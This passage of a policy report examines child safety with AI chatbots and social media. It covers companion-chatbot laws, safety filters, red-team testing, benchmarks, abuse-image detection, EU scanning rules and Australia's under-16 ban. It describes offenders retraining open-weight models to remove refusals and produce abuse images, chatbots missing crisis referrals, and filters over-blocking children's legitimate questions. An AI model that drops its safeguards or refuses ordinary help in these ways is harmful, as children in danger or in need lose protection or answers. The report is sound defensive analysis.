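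The company's reply on crisis referrals is weaker. It says it showed under-18s helpline information more often during the period, but this could be true even if ChatGPT missed a quarter of the cases that needed it.

Common Sense Media campaigns for stricter rules but also receives money from OpenAI and other companies whose products it evaluates, as ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026) points out. Its testers also decided for themselves when a referral was necessary. The test is still good evidence that important protections are unreliable, but it can't show how many real teenagers encounter these failures or are harmed by them.

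### Laws on companion chatbots

*What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) lists twelve US state laws on companion chatbots as of 1 September 2026. Those in New York, California and Hawaii were in force by that date, and the other nine take effect in 2027. All twelve require companies to tell users that they are talking to AI, and to have a procedure for detecting suicidal thoughts and referring users to help. Ten have extra rules for minors, which generally cover sexual content, emotional manipulation and features that prolong use.

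California's first law, in force since 1 January 2026, requires chatbot operators to remind users they know are minors every three hours to take a break. These reminders seem too infrequent to help most of them. In the Common Sense Media survey, young people who had used AI the previous day had spent about an hour with it. A reminder after three hours would reach only the heaviest users, though they may need it most.

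Adam's Law, which California's governor signed on 10 September and which is almost certainly named after Adam Raine, replaces that rule with much stricter ones. From July 2027, companies that allow children to use companion chatbots must assess the risks to children before release, publish a child safety policy and submit to independent audits. They must also turn off long-term memory and push notifications for children by default. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports that the new rules also limit chatbot sessions. If a company concludes that a child is in real and immediate danger of suicide or self-harm, it must either alert a parent whose account is linked to the child's or give the child direct access to a crisis line. Allowing either option is sensible because the parent may be contributing to the child's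 distress.

However, the law gives companies an incentive to exclude children, because a company that identifies and excludes them avoids nearly all these duties. Some companies will probably find that cheaper than making a chatbot safe for a fourteen-year-old. Excluding children would protect them from bad products but also deprive them of good ones, which would go against the Joint Statement's heading on inclusion.

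New York's first law had no special rules for minors, but in October the state adopted some of the strictest. Levy reports that from 1 January 2027, companion chatbots may not flatter users under 18, encourage them to keep secrets, or suggest that the chatbot has emotions or a real relationship with them. The law prohibits a dozen kinds of behaviour in all. The state's attorney general can sue companies that break the law, and a court could order them to pay damages or shut the chatbot down. Companies must also check users' ages and, as LaCasse notes in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*, offer a method that does not involve government identification.

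Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a non-profit that studies data protection, told Levy that several of the categories are broad or undefined. A maths tutor that praises a pupil's mediocre answer, for example, could be encouraging her or flattering her. Connecticut's law raises a different problem because it forbids a company to offer minors a companion chatbot if the company could reasonably foresee that it "is capable of" certain harmful interactions. A determined teenager can occasionally get most general chatbots to give harmful responses, so a cautious company might conclude that it can't offer one to minors.

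It is too early to know whether any of these laws work. Most are not yet in force, and nobody appears to have published a study of whether California's first law has made children safer or less lonely. Researchers could compare children in states whose laws start at different times, but companies may make that difficult by applying the strictest state's rules nationwide.

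## How can AI services be built and checked so that children are safe?

California's audits and New York's list of banned behaviour will help children only if companies know how to find and fix dangerous products. Four recommendations in the Joint Statement deal with this. In ITU's text, these are 3(e) on impact assessments and testing, 4(g) on training data and safety work during development, 4(d) on filters in the finished service, and 4(i) on detecting abuse on platforms. The text does not explain how these measures work or how reliable they are.

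### Impact assessments

A child rights impact assessment should cover all the children a product affects, including those who never use it. An endnote in the Joint Statement refers to a toolbox that UNICEF published in 2025 for these assessments. According to UNICEF's *Assessing child rights impacts in relation to the digital environment*, the toolbox is for any company that develops, deploys or uses digital technology. Its main part is a spreadsheet with reference material, steps to fill in and automatic outputs. UNICEF's *Guidance for Assessors* explains how to complete the spreadsheet and provides sample recommendations for preventing or reducing harm.

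Suppose a company is planning an app for adults that turns photographs into cartoons, but ten-year-olds will use it too. The assessors would start by listing the children it could affect, including those who only appear in other people's pictures. Then they would go through the rights in the Convention. For the right to privacy, they would ask where the app stores pictures of children's faces. For protection from sexual abuse, they would ask whether a pupil could use the app to make a fake nude of a classmate. Freedom of expression counts in the app's favour, because children may enjoy making things with it and would lose that if they were shut out.

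For each risk, the assessors would estimate how serious the harm could be, how many children it might affect and whether anyone could undo it. A fake nude is very hard to remove once it has spread, so the company should deal with that risk first. It might block sexual edits of any photograph, delete uploaded pictures after a day and ask some children to test the button for reporting problems. It would need to repeat the assessment before adding a major feature such as video.

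The method is worth the effort because a test covering only the app's users would have missed the classmate in the photograph. But the company is assessing itself, and a spreadsheet can't show whether its answers are too optimistic.

Many companies also seem unsure how to turn children's rights into engineering requirements. In July 2026 UNICEF held a workshop with 27 experts, including representatives of 14 businesses. UNICEF's *From principles to practice* (2026) reports that participants described product managers as overwhelmed and engineers as focused on functionality. They repeatedly asked for checklists, case studies and clearer standards. The toolbox was already available, so either they didn't know about it or it wasn't specific enough for software engineers. They were also wary of publishing what they find, because doing so candidly could lead to lawsuits, bad publicity and attention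 from regulators.

### Cleaning the training data

A developer that collects billions of pictures from the web will probably collect some child sexual abuse material, as Amazon did. The developer can use hash matching to find known images, then run a classifier over the rest to look for images that nobody has listed yet. The developer then deletes any such images from the training data and reports them where the law requires.

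False alarms matter little when developers filter training data. A developer that discards a million harmless pictures out of several billion loses almost nothing, so it makes sense to remove anything doubtful. Amazon's many false matches did no harm to its training data, and became a problem only because the company reported them all to NCMEC.

Training data has to be cleaned before training because a trained model doesn't store its images as separate files that can be deleted. The surest way to fix a contaminated model is to retrain it, which can be very expensive. Cleaning the data keeps victims' photographs from being used, but it doesn't make a model safe on its own, since image generators can combine things they learned separately.

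### Filters around the model

A typical service checks a conversation at several points. A classifier examines the user's request before the model receives it. The model may also refuse the request if its developer has trained it to. Another classifier then examines the answer or image before the user sees it. The first check can stop an obviously harmful request before the model generates anything, but the last is still needed because a harmless-looking request can have a harmful result.

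Classifiers usually produce a score, and the company decides how high the score must be before the system blocks something. A stricter setting blocks more harmful content but also more legitimate questions. Missing harmful content and blocking legitimate questions both go against recommendation 4(d), which calls for filters that leave age-appropriate information available. A girl who asks whether something a relative did to her was abuse may use many of the same words as an offender, and a filter that blocks her question fails a child who needs an answer. Companies should therefore measure how many legitimate questions they block as well as how much harmful content gets through.

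The right answer also depends on who is asking. *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI* (Arif, Borah and Mihalcea, 2026) tested models with realistic questions from children aged 7–11. Compared with prompts that gave no sign of a child, prompts that hinted at one improved the models' safety scores by 8.6–46.8%, and an explicit instruction about age improved them by a further 9.9–30.4%. So the models could often answer a child more suitably, but didn't when the prompt gave no sign of one.

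This is difficult for services that children share with adults. Participants in UNICEF's workshop pointed out that stronger protections for children can make a product less useful or attractive to adults, and that families often share a device. UNICEF concludes that companies need to give every user a minimum level of protection on any service that children use, along with age assurance that respects people's rights. The minimum matters most when a child is using an adult's account.

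### Testing, and why it can be a crime

In adversarial testing, testers pose as a determined offender or a child in crisis, record where the safeguards fail, and repeat the test after the developer fixes the problem. Under 4(g), this should happen repeatedly during development, which is sensible because a change that fixes one fault can cause another. Some of ChatGPT's protections for teenagers got worse after OpenAI launched a product meant to improve them.

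Testing an AI model's safeguards is fairly simple for most dangers. A tester can ask for advice on extreme dieting, and no one has broken the law if the model gives it. But if a tester checks whether an image generator will make child sexual abuse material and the safeguards fail, the tester has created an illegal image.

Hanson (2025), a Home Office minister, wrote in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* that companies in the United Kingdom were therefore "legally blocked, or face significant legal risk" if they tested for such images. This meant they couldn't tell when their safeguards failed or whether a repair had worked.

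In the UK, the Crime and Policing Act 2026 lets the government make regulations that give authorised testers a defence against prosecution. The defence can cover abuse images, extreme pornography, intimate images made without consent, and text such as advice on grooming. The government may charge fees, attach conditions to an authorisation and make it a crime to break them. In a House of Lords debate reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025), the conditions were described as "rigorous". The power to make these regulations has been in force since 29 June 2026, but a tester has no protection until the regulations exist and the government has authorised that tester.

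Authorisation is a good idea, because without it an offender could claim to be doing safety research. But a small company or a university may find the process too slow or expensive. The defence also applies only under UK law, which is a problem for a company whose engineers and servers are in several countries. US federal law also makes it a crime to produce or possess such images, and does not appear to have a comparable defence for testers. Developers there can check whether a model refuses a request and stop the process before an image exists. This is a useful test of refusals, but it doesn't show what the model would have produced.

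Even where testing is legal, companies have reasons to test too little. Some participants in UNICEF's workshop said testing takes time and money, can delay a launch and may create legal or reputational risks. They suggested a safety label or certificate as a reward for companies that test properly. Parents might well look for one, but it would be useful only if someone outside the company did the testing or at least checked it.

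### Models that anyone can download

All these safeguards work best on a hosted model, which runs on the company's computers. Users can reach it only through the company's service, so every request passes through the filters, and the company can close accounts or fix a weakness for everyone at once.

The developer of an open-weight model publishes the trained model for anyone to download. The filters are usually separate programs, so a person who runs the model at home can leave them out. Refusals are part of the model, but further training can weaken or remove them. The developer can't see what happens to the copies or recall them.

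A British government factsheet, *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), reports that offenders alter ordinary AI models to produce abuse images and sell the results at a considerable profit. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) found a web page with links to models that imitated the appearance of 128 named victims.

The Act makes it a crime to adapt, possess, supply or offer a model optimised for this purpose, with a maximum sentence of five years. The images were already illegal in the UK, but the altered models were not. The offence is not aimed at the developers of the original models, so a developer that releases an image generator without cleaning its training data or testing how easily others could misuse it would not commit this offence.

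Such a developer would be going against 4(g), but it also says that models which address child safety risks should be "accessible and adaptable". A school could run an open-weight model on its own computers without sending pupils' conversations to a company, or adapt it to a language that large companies neglect. But the same adaptability lets others remove the safeguards. The most a developer can do is clean the data before release and test the model both with and without its safeguards.

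### How well do models perform?

Several research groups have tested how AI models respond to children, or to people who want to harm children. The most detailed results come from *CAREBench* (Krishna-Kumar, Lau and colleagues, 2026), a study led by the company Handshake AI. It uses 500 prompts, written with the help of AI, to cover twelve kinds of risk. In four of these, a child is the user and might, for instance, become emotionally dependent on the chatbot. In the other eight, someone is trying to use the model against a child, for example to impersonate a trusted adult. None of the prompts asks for sexual material, so the test avoids the legal problem of abuse images.

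A clinical psychologist checked the prompts about mental illness and therapy, and a specialist who works with abused children checked those about grooming. The psychologist and thirty parents then judged a sample of answers, and the researchers used their verdicts to calibrate a panel of three AI models that marked the rest. An answer failed if, for example, it helped someone harm a child or deepened a child's unhealthy reliance on AI. It could also fail for not directing a child to sources of help.

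The best of the seven leading models failed on 2% of the prompts (about 10 out of 500) and the worst on 58% (about 290). Since all seven were on the market at about the same time, a gap this large suggests the worst results were due more to developers' priorities than to the limits of the technology.

Small differences between models probably mean little, because people don't always agree on what a good answer is. When a second parent judged some of the same answers, the two parents agreed 78% of the time. GPT-5.4 was also one of the three AI judges and wrote some of the answers, so it may have favoured its own. The test does not measure how bad a failure was. It also doesn't penalise a model for being too cautious, so one that refused to answer anything would get a perfect score but be useless to a child in distress. Krishna-Kumar and colleagues recommend using it alongside tests that catch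 excessive caution.

Two earlier studies also found serious weaknesses. *Safe-Child-LLM* (Jiao, Murali and colleagues, 2025) tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and others for two age groups, 7–12 and 13–17. Krishna-Kumar and colleagues object that its 200 prompts came from collections written with adults in mind. *SproutBench* (Xing, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested 47 models for three age bands, from early childhood to 18. It found that models with higher interactivity scores tended to have lower age-appropriateness scores (a correlation of −0.48, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship). This fits the worry that features which make chatbots engaging also make them less suitable for children, but it does not prove that a company has to choose between the two, since some models may do well on both.

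Children often talk to a chatbot for a long time, and a model that handles the first question well may do worse later. Arif and colleagues simulated longer conversations and found that answer quality fell by as much as 0.959 points on a scale from 1 to 5. *Raising the Bar for Chinese Adolescent LLM Safety* (2026) used both single questions and longer exchanges to test 13 open-weight models in Chinese. Even the leading models gave some answers bad enough to receive negative scores. The paper warns that its scores do not show whether a model is suitable for teenagers to use unsupervised.

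The same warning applies to other tests. Researchers or AI models write the prompts, not children, and a real eight-year-old may be vaguer, more persistent or more easily misled than a simulated one. Testing with real children would be more realistic but could expose them to the harm the researchers are looking for. Companies at UNICEF's workshop were unsure whether children should take part in testing at all. Scores also go out of date quickly because developers keep replacing their models, and scores from studies that used different prompts and marking schemes can't be compared.

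UNICEF wants more evaluation of AI to be independent of AI companies. On 23 September 2026 it hosted an event in New York with the UN Human Rights Office and Humane Intelligence, a non-profit that evaluates AI, to mark the launch of the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation. In UNICEF's *Putting children at the centre of independent AI evaluation* (2026), published on 8 October, Henrietta Ridley, who leads its work on AI, warns that children's experience of AI varies with their age, language, culture and circumstances. Evidence from Arif and colleagues supports her. They found that models were not equally safe in different languages and country contexts, so a model that passes a safety test in English may still be unsafe for a child who speaks Swahili.

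Lily Caprani, UNICEF's head of global advocacy, wants evaluations to cover learning and development as well as serious harm. This would be a useful addition, because most existing tests check for bad answers, and an AI tutor that was safe but taught nothing would pass them. It would also be harder, because you can't tell from a single reply whether a child has learned something.

### Finding abuse on platforms

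Safeguards in AI products can't stop people from sharing abuse images made with other tools, so platforms also have to look for these images. Hash matching, which compares digital fingerprints of images, is the most reliable method for finding those that police or specialist organisations have already confirmed and listed. Some of these fingerprints stay almost the same when someone resizes or slightly alters a picture, so it can still be matched.

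British border officers use the same idea to check phones and laptops. A scan takes about 15 seconds, and the software alerts the officer if the device contains an abuse image from the national police database, without showing it or downloading anything else. *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes clear that the scan finds nothing if a device holds only new abuse images that are not in the database.

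AI makes this weakness more serious, because an offender can produce new pictures faster than anyone can find and list them. To detect new pictures, a platform needs a classifier that estimates from a picture's content whether it shows abuse. Classifiers make mistakes, and when abuse images are rare, even a very accurate one produces mostly false alarms.

Suppose people upload 10 million images to a platform, and 100 of them are abusive. A classifier catches 99% of the abusive images and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. It finds 99 of the 100 abusive images, but it also flags about 10,000 harmless ones. Of the roughly 10,100 flagged images, only about 1% show abuse.

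Lowering the error rate helps a great deal, as the next table shows for the same 10 million images.

| Harmless images wrongly flagged | False alarms | Abusive images found | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | About 10,000 | 99 | 1% |
| 0.01% | About 1,000 | 99 | 9% |
| 0.001% | About 100 | 99 | 50% |

The table is slightly too optimistic, because a platform that makes its classifier more cautious about flagging images will usually miss more abuse. The platform would need a better classifier to cut false alarms and still find 99 images.

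Human reviewers can remove most of the false alarms before the platform reports anyone. If each image took 30 seconds, one person could check all 10,100 in about 84 hours, which is affordable for a large company. However, if the reviewers wrongly confirmed just 1% of the false alarms, the platform would still report about 100 innocent people, roughly as many as the real cases. Review also reduces privacy, because a stranger would look at all 10,000 harmless pictures, which might include family holidays at the beach or a photograph that a mother took for her child's doctor.

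The classifier's flags are much more accurate if the platform checks only accounts it has a reason to suspect. Suppose it checks 10,000 images from accounts that other users have reported, and 100 of the images are abusive. The same classifier finds 99 of these and raises about 10 false alarms, so about 91% of its flags are right. But the platform misses any abusive images in accounts that nobody has reported.

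### Private and encrypted messages

The dispute is sharpest over private messages. Many services protect them with end-to-end encryption, so only the sender and recipient can read them. A platform can still check these messages through client-side scanning, in which software on the user's phone examines a picture before encryption or after decryption.

Supporters of scanning have a strong case. Offenders share abuse images in private because they know the images are illegal, and the children in them can rarely report it because some are too young and others depend on their abuser. If platforms may search only suspects' accounts, they will miss offenders whom nobody suspects. Hash matching for known images also reveals nothing about the other pictures in a conversation, and IWF argues that it protects privacy. For a woman whose abuse was photographed years ago, a ban on matching would leave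 strangers free to keep exchanging the pictures.

Opponents also have a strong case. Scanning everyone's messages treats millions of people as suspects without evidence. Client-side scanning also puts a search tool on every phone, and a government could later expand the list of material it searches for to include, for example, banned political images. A group of security researchers concluded in 2021 that it amounted to bulk interception spread across people's devices. Children lose privacy too, and some need a private way to ask for help. Determined offenders could switch to software that doesn't scan.

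Breyer (2026) reports in *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate* that nearly 600 security and privacy scientists have signed an open letter against indiscriminate scanning. Breyer campaigns against it himself, but the number is still notable because these scientists are qualified to judge whether it could be done safely.

### The rules in the European Union

The EU has argued about this since 2022, when the European Commission proposed a permanent law that included scanning encrypted messages. Critics call the proposal "Chat Control". Meanwhile, a temporary exception to EU privacy law let companies scan messages voluntarily. The Commission wanted to extend the exception to April 2028, but the European Parliament rejected the extension on 26 March 2026 by 311 votes to 228, according to the European Parliament's *Extension of the temporary derogation from the ePrivacy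 Directive* (2026). The exception lapsed on 3 April.

Parliament voted again on 9 July. Members voted 314 to 276 to reject the extension, but it survived because rejection at that stage needs a majority of all members, including those who don't vote. According to the European Parliament's *Temporary derogation from certain provisions of the ePrivacy Directive* (2026), Parliament also excluded messages with end-to-end encryption from the scheme.

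The Council, which represents the member states, accepted this on 23 July to restore the legal basis quickly. CADE Project's *Council of the EU approves interim rules to resume voluntary detection* (2026) reports that companies may again search messages for abuse material and grooming until 3 April 2028. Euronews' *EU temporarily extends controversial chat-scanning regime until 2028* (2026) notes that apps such as WhatsApp and Signal are exempt because they use end-to-end encryption. The Council added that it had not committed to the same exemption in the permanent law.

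Negotiators have nevertheless left encrypted messages out of the permanent law for now, according to *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning* (2026), a digest by the anoni.net community. They still disagree about what companies may look for in other messages. Rudl's *EU-Staaten und Parlament weiter uneins* (2026), an article for the German news site netzpolitik.org, reports that a sixth round of talks ended in late September without agreement on private chats.

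The digest's Chinese edition, *歐盟 Chat Control 協商裡的加密與自願掃描範圍* (2026), gives more detail from a leaked German diplomatic cable of 18 November. At least nine governments want companies to be allowed to search for known images, new images and grooming. Others would leave out grooming, and some would allow only known images. France and Hungary treat grooming as a red line. A Spanish representative argued for a broad scope by citing more than 1,000 abuse videos that a Spanish group had found on TikTok. The finding is shocking, but it is weak evidence for searching private messages, since an outside group evidently found the videos without doing so.

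The Commission argues more convincingly that some companies do not search on a large scale throughout the EU because they are unsure what the law allows. A permanent law would reduce that uncertainty, even if it covered only known images.

According to the same cable, Parliament wants searches to be limited to specific users, approved in advance and restricted to known images. Rudl (2026) reports in *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen* that a judge would have to give the approval. The first two conditions answer the main objections to mass scanning. The third is harder to justify alongside them. Classifiers for new images produce too many false alarms when a platform checks everyone, but far fewer when it checks only suspects, so they would be most useful in targeted searches. Parliament's earlier position on the temporary rules made more sense in this respect, because it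 allowed searches for new images and grooming in specific cases that someone had reported, as the European Parliament's *Extension of the temporary derogation from the ePrivacy Directive* shows.

The talks have become tense. Ireland, which chairs the Council, describes Parliament's negotiators as inflexible and wants to move the talks to a higher political level. Rudl writes that Ireland may be trying to bypass them, though it reportedly denies having contacted the leaders of Parliament's political groups. Member states' ambassadors were due to discuss a new mandate on 2 December, and the next round of talks is planned for 8 December. If the talks fail, the temporary rules will still apply until April 2028.

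### What would satisfy the Joint Statement?

EU governments that want a broad scope could cite recommendation 4(i)'s call to detect grooming and identify offenders "at an earlier stage", while the European Parliament could cite the same recommendation's condition that any restriction must take privacy into account.

Hash matching on services without end-to-end encryption probably fits the recommendation best. It finds known images early and reveals little about anything else, and staff can check the matches before reporting anyone. A classifier that searches everybody's private messages for grooming fits it worst. The human oversight that 4(i) also calls for would itself harm privacy, because strangers would read thousands of innocent conversations, including children's.

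Encrypted services can do a good deal to protect children without reading messages. They can, by default, stop unknown adults from contacting children, act on reports from users, and look for suspicious behaviour, such as an adult messaging dozens of children they have no connection with. A phone can also detect a nude picture and warn the child before she opens or sends it, without telling the company or the police. Apple already offers such a feature. Such a warning would not lead investigators to an offender, which is an aim of 4(i), but it could stop some children from sending a picture that an offender might later use against them.

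## Should age limits keep children off AI services and social media?

The Joint Statement does not recommend a minimum age for social media or AI. Recommendation 4(c) only suggests that governments consider age assurance where it is necessary and proportionate, and an age check doesn't have to lead to a ban. For example, a service that learns a user is thirteen could let her keep her account but filter her results or block messages from strangers. ITU's text also protects children's access to information suited to their age.

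The Joint Statement does not endorse Australia's ban on social media accounts for under-16s, or mention Australia, but readers of UN News could easily have thought it backed the ban. Lennon described the ban there before he named the Joint Statement, under the words "Australia leads the way". Other outlets also covered the two together. Digital Watch's *UN warns of rising AI-driven threats to child safety* describes governments as "tightening policies, led by Australia's social media ban" in the same paragraph as the UN agencies' demands. JURIST mentioned the ban too, but added that some rights groups call such measures an "ineffective quick fix".

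### How Australia's ban works

The Australian parliament passed the law on 29 November 2024, and it took effect on 10 December 2025. Platforms must take "reasonable steps" to prevent children under 16 from having accounts. The Australian Department of Infrastructure's *Social media minimum age and age assurance trial fact sheet* explains that platforms are responsible for this rather than parents or young people, who face no penalties. Fraser and Griffiths's briefing for members of parliament, *Online Safety Amendment (Social Media Minimum Age) Bill 2024*, notes that the bill did not require platforms to use a particular technology. It left the guidelines to the eSafety Commissioner, Australia's online safety regulator.

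The regulator has focused on ten platforms: Facebook, Instagram, Kick, Reddit, Snapchat, Threads, TikTok, Twitch, X and YouTube. None of them is a chatbot, although X has Grok built in. Companies must assess for themselves whether the law covers them, and a few smaller ones, including Bluesky and Yubo, have told the regulator that it covers them. The ban applies only to accounts, so a twelve-year-old can still watch any video that a platform shows to logged-out users.

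A platform can have some fourteen-year-old users without breaking the law. To establish a breach, the regulator has to prove that the company failed to put appropriate systems in place, according to eSafety's *Social Media Minimum Age* (2026), a report on compliance in the first three months. The maximum fine was originally A$49.5 million. In mid-2026 the government proposed doubling it for systematic breaches. Critics quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons considered this premature. The higher maximum applied by November, according to The Express Tribune's *Australia social media teen ban a 'modest' step* (2026).

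Lennon reports that the government justified the ban with a study it had commissioned. In the study, almost two thirds of children aged 10 to 15 had seen hateful, violent or distressing content, mostly on social media, and more than half had been cyberbullied. These are good reasons to act, but they don't show that closing accounts would help. A child can see violent videos without an account, and bullies can move to a service the law doesn't cover.

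### Did children leave?

Platforms removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts by mid-December 2025, and over 310,000 more by early March. Fewer children than that were affected, because many had several accounts and some accounts were no longer in use. Surveys give a better idea of what happened to the children. The regulator, eSafety, questioned 898 parents of 8- to 15-year-olds in January and early February. It is also running a two-year study with Stanford University's Social Media Lab and has published the children's answers from March.

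| Measure | Before the ban | After it began |
|---|---|---|
| Children with an account, according to parents | 49.7% | 31.3% |
| Under-16s with an account, according to the two-year study | 52.4% | 42.1% |
| Under-16s using social media, with or without an account | 85.9% | 81.5% |
| Children who felt they were missing out by not having social media | 43.3% | 36.3% |

According to the parents, more than a third of the children with accounts lost them, while the two-year study suggests that about a fifth did. The two surveys covered different families and probably different ages, and some parents may not have known about accounts their children had kept or reopened. The study found that parents had become less aware of what some children did on social media, particularly girls and 10- to 12-year-olds. This is an unwelcome side effect because a child who hides an account is less likely to tell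 a parent about a threatening message.

Use fell by only about 5%, because many children had never needed an account of their own. This figure might slightly understate the fall, since the children were three months older by the second survey and would normally have used social media more. The sample is also fairly small. CADE's *eSafety finds early decline in under-16 social media account ownership* reports that 4,121 families took part before the ban, and the researchers followed up 1,021 of them and analysed 803.

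An independent study in the British Medical Journal found even less change. Xinhua's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact* (2026) reports that researchers led by the University of Newcastle in Australia questioned 408 adolescents aged 12 to 17 before the ban and three months into it. More than 85% of the under-16s were still using restricted platforms. Daily use stayed level among 12- to 13-year-olds, fell slightly among 14- to 15-year-olds and rose among those over 16. The ban doesn't affect the older teenagers, so the rise in their use hints that use by 14- and 15-year-olds might also have risen without it, though the study had too few participants to establish this.

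Some children got around the rules. In the same study, 15–19% used a fake account, 9–29% used someone else's, and up to 11% used a private browser mode. But many didn't have to, since two thirds of the parents in the regulator's survey whose child still had an account said the platform had not yet asked for an age check. Roughly seven in ten children who had an account on Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat or TikTok before the ban still had one on that platform. ABC News exaggerated this result by applying the figure to all underage children.

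The regulator also found that some platforms made evasion easy. At least one invited users who had given an age under 16 to take a test that could raise their recorded age. Some allowed ten or more attempts at the same test. A parent who reported her own child's account might have to supply a lawyer's letter. These are design choices, so stricter enforcement could change them. In October 2026 the communications minister, Anika Wells, said that the regulator was preparing a case in the Federal Court over Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube. Stanciuc (2026), in *Social media ban*, notes that the regulator had not yet filed it. Meta replies that it has removed access to more than 750,000 Facebook and Instagram accounts it believed belonged to under-16s.

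### Are they better off?

Nobody knows yet whether age limits benefit children. Some children in the two-year study reported better relationships and less pressure to be on social media, while others felt less connected to their friends. Most noticed no effect. Teachers and school officials who advise the regulator had worried about vulnerable children during the summer holidays, but did not see the problems they feared. Complaints to the regulator about cyberbullying and image-based abuse involving under-16s did not change notably in January and February from a year earlier.

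Some people feared that children would replace social media with chatbots. *Australia's social media ban for under-16s has had limited impact so far* (Holt, 2026) reports that children's use of AI chatbots did not change significantly. This is only mildly reassuring, because most children had stayed on social media and few needed a replacement.

### The challenge in the High Court

Two cases against Australia's social media ban reached the country's highest court on 3 November 2026. The Digital Freedom Project, a Sydney rights group, argues that the ban violates the freedom of political communication implied in Australia's constitution. Reddit makes a similar argument, raises privacy concerns, and says it does not belong in the same category as the other platforms. Its lawyer called the law a "profound restriction on political debate", according to AsiaOne's *Reddit blasts 'inept' Australian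 social media ban as challenge airs in court* (2026).

Stephen Lloyd, for the government, replied that the burden on free speech was "indirect and modest". He said that the ban does not single out any political opinion and that children can still see some content without an account. These are fair points, but reading a debate is a poor substitute for taking part in it. Lloyd also said that the ban's positive effects were proven. The regulator's evaluation does not support this, because it describes March as too early to judge whether the policy was achieving its aims.

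ABC News' *Australia's highest court hears challenges to social media ban for children* (2026) reports that two 15-year-olds who were originally plaintiffs left the case because they were worried they might have to pay legal costs if it failed. One of them, Noah Jones, who has since turned 16, told reporters that the ban was a step towards censorship. His mother said she was "fiercely afraid" of social media but thought the ban would leave young people not knowing how to use it safely.

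The judges have not yet ruled or set a date for their ruling. A government defeat would encourage opponents of similar laws in other countries, but courts there would not have to follow the ruling, because the case is about Australia's constitution.

### Other countries

Greece has passed a ban for under-15s, according to The Express Tribune. In June, Xinhua also listed Britain, France, Spain, Norway and Türkiye as advancing similar legislation, and Lennon had earlier named Malaysia and Canada. It is unclear exactly how many of these plans had become law by December 2026, because news reports tend to group bills and announcements with enacted laws. Wells is trying to form an alliance of countries to press large technology companies on child safety.

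Most of this activity is about social media. Slovakia's draft law would also cover AI services, and Italy's 2025 law on AI lets children under 14 use AI only with a parent's consent. The American laws on companion chatbots mostly regulate how the products behave towards minors.

### How does a service find out someone's age?

Every method of checking age reduces privacy to some degree. According to Inside Privacy's *Ofcom and ICO issue joint statement on age assurance*, the British regulators for online safety and data protection acknowledge that all age assurance involves processing personal data. Some methods process much more data than others.

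| Method | Main weakness | What it reveals |
|---|---|---|
| The user enters a date of birth | Children can lie | A birth date, possibly false |
| A model looks for clues in the user's posts and behaviour | Can take months to flag a child | Much of what the user does on the service |
| A model estimates age from a picture of the face | Unreliable close to the age limit | A picture of the face |
| The user shows an identity document or uses a bank-based check | Some people have no documents or bank account | Often a name and exact birth date |
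| The phone or app store passes on an age range | Often depends on an age someone entered earlier, and families share devices | Only an age range to the service, but more to the phone or app-store company |

Meta uses the second method, scanning posts and captions for clues such as birthday parties and school grades. It would prefer the last, with one reliable signal from the operating system or app store. Users would not have to prove their age to each app, but Apple and Google would have more control. The regulator observed that some platforms, which it did not name, had called for such checks for years but still had not adopted the signals already available.

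Estimating age from a face is convenient because the user needs no documents. The regulator considers it effective for people well above or below the age limit but warns that error rates are higher near 16. Its compliance report does not give those rates, although they matter a great deal because the law's cutoff is 16.

An invented example shows why. Suppose a model's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.5 years, so about two thirds of its estimates are within 1.5 years of the true age. The table shows the chance of passing if the model must estimate an age of 16 or over, and how that chance changes if the platform allows five attempts, the most that the regulator regards as good practice. The last column shows the chance if the platform requires an estimate of at least 19.

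| True age | Passes at 16, one attempt | Passes at 16, five attempts | Passes at 19, one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 2% | 11% | Almost 0% |
| 14½ | 16% | 58% | 0.1% |
| 15½ | 37% | 90% | 1% |
| 16½ | 63% | 99% | 5% |
| 20 | Almost 100% | Almost 100% | 75% |

The five-attempt column understates how well the technology works, because it treats each attempt as independent. If a model overestimates a girl's age once, it will probably do so again. Still, a child can change the lighting or put on make-up, and a platform that allows ten attempts gives her a much better chance of passing.

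Requiring an estimated age of at least 19 keeps out nearly all the younger children. But 95% of those aged sixteen and a half, and a quarter of 20-year-olds, would then need another method, such as an identity document, to use a service they are legally entitled to use. The regulator recommends a similar sequence, in which platforms start with easier checks and move to stronger ones when in doubt. This makes sense, but it means a stricter ban would require more adults and older teenagers to show documents. The EDPB (2025), the EU body that brings together European data protection authorities, says the child's best interests should be a primary consideration in age checks.

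### A minimum age or safer design?

A good argument for a minimum age is that it applies to a child's classmates too. A parent who keeps a thirteen-year-old off Instagram may leave her as the only one in her class without it, but she misses much less if the law keeps everyone off. The Australian results fit this argument, as parents felt less pressure and fewer children felt they were missing out, even though most children who had accounts kept them. A ban is also simple to explain, and it doesn't depend on companies redesigning products that make money by holding users' attention.

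Many rights groups would rather change the products than set age limits. The Express Tribune reports that more than 130 groups and experts have called on governments to restrict social media instead of children. 5Rights Foundation wants AI systems to respect children's rights by default. UNICEF similarly calls for minimum protections on any service that children use.

In the OSCE's *Joint Declaration on the Right to Freedom of Expression* (2026), four international experts on free expression wrote that blanket bans on social media accounts "may have a disproportionate impact" on children's freedom of expression, especially for those without offline alternatives. A gay teenager in a small town, for instance, may know nobody nearby to talk to. The experts, who adopted the text on 4 May, hold mandates from the UN, the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), the Organization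 of American States and the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights.

The word "may" leaves room for a ban that passes the usual test in human rights law. The restriction must have a basis in law, pursue a legitimate aim, and be necessary and proportionate. The experts do not say whether Australia's law passes. They prefer safety by design, including making accounts private by default and removing infinite scrolling, which gives users no natural place to stop. They also warn that some age-assurance methods create serious privacy problems. They think relying too much on chatbots for advice and companionship may distort children's view of relationships, but they don't propose an age limit for AI.

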